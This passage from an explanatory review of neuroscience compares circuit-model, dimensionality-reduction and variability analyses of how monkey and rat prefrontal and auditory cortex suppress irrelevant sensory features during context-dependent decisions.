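Here y is the activity of the recorded neurons, x the activity of the circuit's nodes, u the task inputs and z the choice. The function f sets negative values to zero. The matrix w_rec contains the connections between nodes. Each column of Q is one node's pattern of population activity, and the columns are orthogonal. The fitting procedure penalises errors in both y and z, so the circuit has to perform the task as well as reproduce the activity.

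The circuit has eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Each node has a fixed role, so the latent axes have a meaning, unlike those in an ordinary state-space model.

Langdon and Engel first tested the method on an artificial network of 50 units they had trained on the task. The fitted circuit explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity. Each sensory node in the circuit excited the matching choice node, and each context node inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature.

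They then checked this result against the network's real connections W, which the fitting had not used. The circuit's connections should match QᵀWQ, and the two had a correlation of 0.89. The researchers also weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes. To do this in the full network, they added multiples of qᵢqⱼᵀ to W, where qᵢ and qⱼ are the columns of Q for the receiving and sending nodes. As predicted, colour began to affect the network's choices in the motion context. Circuits fitted to 200 trained networks fell into three groups with different connections, but all three suppressed the irrelevant feature.

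They then fitted the circuit to the monkey recordings. They report 727 neurons from monkey A and 574 from monkey F, but they kept only neurons with at least four correct trials in every condition, which left 483 and 323. In both monkeys, responses along the circuit's motion and colour axes were significantly weaker when the corresponding feature was irrelevant. The circuit again contained inhibitory connections from the context nodes to the irrelevant sensory nodes.

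The eight axes accounted for 11.0% of the total variance in monkey A and 7.0% in monkey F. The circuit fitted the activity along these axes well, with an R² of 0.88 and 0.76 on held-out trials. It provides little information about the remaining activity, which may include other signals about the task.

### Why both results can be correct

When Langdon and Engel set all the connections in w_rec to zero and fitted the model again, the new fit gave different axes, along which the irrelevant feature was much less suppressed, largely matching the earlier results. They concluded that both kinds of representation exist in the recordings and that the next question is which of them affects behaviour.

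Both can exist if activity along one direction follows motion in both contexts, while activity along another follows motion only when it is relevant. An axis along the first direction then shows no suppression, an axis along the second shows complete suppression, and an axis halfway between them shows a response half as strong when motion is irrelevant as when it is relevant. Because the amount of suppression depends on the axis, the question of whether the irrelevant feature is suppressed has no single answer for the whole population.

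The form of each model also influences which axes it finds. Without recurrent connections, the context nodes cannot affect the sensory nodes, so the model cannot suppress them. In the full circuit, suppression is the most obvious solution. If the same nodes were active in both contexts, the equation for x would be linear with the same weights, and the context input would only add a constant, so motion would affect the choice equally in both contexts. Some nodes must therefore fall silent when the context changes, and silencing the choice nodes would block both features.

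Langdon and Engel tested whether the task alone determined the circuit by shuffling the neural responses across conditions and fitting the model again. The connections varied more from fit to fit than they did with the real data, so the recordings constrain the circuit. The test does not rule out models with a different form, such as Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' linear models.

The version without recurrent connections is also not quite the same as the original analysis. Its axes explained only 0.6% of the variance in monkey A and 1.1% in monkey F. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues report that their task-related axes each explained between 1 and 9%, about as much as Mante and colleagues' axes did, although the two groups processed the data differently.

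### Trials on which the monkeys made mistakes

If suppression keeps the irrelevant feature out of the decision, it should be weaker when the monkey answers incorrectly. Langdon and Engel tested this on trials in which colour and motion indicated different targets, because errors on those trials are more likely to come from a failure to use the context. In both monkeys and both contexts, the irrelevant feature was less suppressed on error trials than on correct ones.

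This links the suppressed representation to behaviour, but a choice signal could also explain the result. On these trials, a monkey that makes a mistake chooses the target favoured by the irrelevant feature. Suppose that activity along the motion axis also contains a weak choice signal. In the colour context, the motion and choice signals would oppose each other on correct trials and add up on error trials, so motion would seem less suppressed on errors even if the motion signal were unchanged. Langdon and Engel report that choice signals do not explain the suppression itself, but the comparison with error trials needs the same check.

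The test also used averages from few conditions, because only 16 error conditions in monkey A and 26 in monkey F had at least one trial for every neuron in the analysis.

### Stimulating the artificial network

Langdon and Engel returned to the 50-unit network to find out which kind of axis matters for behaviour. They fitted a linear decoder that predicted the direction and strength of motion from the network's activity, with an R² of 0.53 on test data. The motion signal was about equally strong in both contexts along the decoder's axis, but it was suppressed in the colour context along the circuit's motion axis.

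They then pushed the network's activity along each axis by the same amount. Pushing towards "right" along the circuit's axis made the network choose right more often in the motion context, while pushing along the decoder's axis barely changed its choices. So in this network, a decoder can recover the irrelevant feature from activity that has little influence on the output, and successful decoding is not evidence against a suppression mechanism.

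The comparison has a weakness, though, because the decoder's axis consists of probe weights and the circuit's axis is an activity pattern. Pushing activity along the probe weights may have little effect simply because the network's activity does not normally vary in that direction. A fairer comparison would have used the decoder's activation pattern, or axes found by targeted dimensionality reduction, since Mante and colleagues predicted activity from the task variables and did not use a decoder of this kind.

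The case for suppression is still strong for the artificial network, because Langdon and Engel also found the predicted connections and changed behaviour by altering them. They could not run a comparable test in the monkeys, so they inferred from the fitted circuit, the error trials and the similarity to the network that monkey prefrontal cortex uses the suppressed representation. The recordings are also compatible with Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' models, which can account for the activity without an inhibitory circuit.

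### Different rats, different solutions

All three analyses are meant to find the mechanism that prefrontal cortex uses in this task, but there may be more than one. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats on an auditory version. The rats heard a 1.3-second series of short sounds, each from the left or right and high or low in pitch. Depending on the context, they had to report either which side or which pitch was more common. Targeted dimensionality reduction of 3,495 neurons from seven rats gave the same result as in the monkeys, with the irrelevant feature still present in the neural activity.

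The lasting effect of one sound on the decision is s·i, as in the earlier example. If the subscripts "rel" and "irr" stand for the contexts in which a feature is relevant and irrelevant, the difference between the contexts is

s_rel·i_rel − s_irr·i_irr = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

A bar marks the average over the two contexts, and Δ marks the difference between them. The term s̄·Δi is the contribution of changes in the input, and Δs·ī is the contribution of changes in the dynamics. Pagan and colleagues split the change in the input into a part along the choice axis and a part perpendicular to it. If the line attractor has the same direction in both contexts, every network that solves the task combines these three components in some proportion.

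Pagan and colleagues built networks with many different combinations. All the networks performed the task, and targeted dimensionality reduction produced similar plots for each. Networks trained in the usual way mostly relied on changes in the dynamics, so a trained network that resembles the brain may be only one of many possible solutions.

Part of the disagreement also comes from how researchers write the equations. Let r be the firing rates, W the connections, i the input and g each unit's response curve:

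dr/dt = −r + g(Wr + i)

Context can move a unit to a steeper or flatter part of its curve. If D contains the slopes, small changes in r follow −r + DWr + Di, so a change in D alters both the dynamics and the effective input. If we instead write the equation for the total input to each unit, x = Wr + i, small changes follow −x + WDx + i. The slopes don't multiply the input in this version, so any effect of context appears as a change in the dynamics.

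Mante and colleagues used the second form, which could not have revealed a change in the effective input. Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector in their own networks, and regard it as a local description of the inhibitory circuit. Pagan and colleagues classify an idealised version of that circuit as one that changes the input at right angles to the choice axis. The same network can therefore count as an example of either mechanism.

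The components differ measurably in timing. If context changes the input along the choice axis, a relevant sound immediately moves the activity further along that axis than an irrelevant one does. With the other two components, this difference develops gradually. The rats varied widely in how quickly it developed, and a rat's result for pitch did not predict its result for location.

If selection takes time, a sound just before the decision should have nearly the same influence on a rat's choice whether or not it is relevant. Pagan and colleagues estimated the speed of selection from neural responses to sounds in the first half of each series, and separately from the influence of sounds in the second half on the rats' choices. The two measures correlated at −0.73 across 14 points, one for each feature in each rat. The correlation is negative because a neural difference that grows with time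 after a sound produces a behavioural difference that shrinks as the decision approaches.

Some of the variation between rats is probably measurement error, since the number of neurons per rat ranged from 54 to 2,047. But such error would not produce a correlation with behaviour on different sounds, so at least some of the variation seems to be real. The method cannot distinguish a change in the dynamics from a change in the input at right angles to the choice axis, so much of the question that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues could not answer remains open.

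### Selection in the auditory cortex

*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (Barbosa, Proville and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence that selection can begin before information reaches the prefrontal cortex. The study reanalysed recordings from rats that heard sounds and had to respond to their pitch in one context and their location in the other. Neurons in the primary auditory cortex encoded both features along axes that stayed the same across contexts. When a feature was relevant, the sound that called for a response produced activity along an additional "selection axis". The prefrontal cortex encoded only the relevant feature.

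This resembles the example with two directions, one that always follows a feature and one that follows it only when the feature is relevant. Barbosa and colleagues propose that signals from the prefrontal cortex change the sensitivity of two groups of auditory neurons, so that each group passes on its preferred feature in only one context. A network model predicted that such neurons would fire at different rates in the two contexts even before the sound, and the recordings contained groups of this kind. However, the relevant sound also determined whether the rat should lick, so activity along the selection axis could partly reflect the coming response.

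Pagan and colleagues cite Rodgers and DeWeese (2014), who first reported these recordings, as evidence against early gating, and Barbosa and colleagues' reanalysis as evidence for it. They also warn that how strongly an area responds to a feature is a poor guide to how much that response contributes to the choice. For example, if s = (1, 0), a relevant input of (1, 0) moves the decision by 1, while an irrelevant input of (0, 2) is twice as strong and does not move it at all.

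Pagan and colleagues suggest that the use of early gating may vary between tasks and individuals, and perhaps within an individual. Monkey F could be an example, because its prefrontal cortex represented motion much as monkey A's did but colour quite differently. Two monkeys are too few to tell whether this difference is ordinary variation or peculiar to monkey F.
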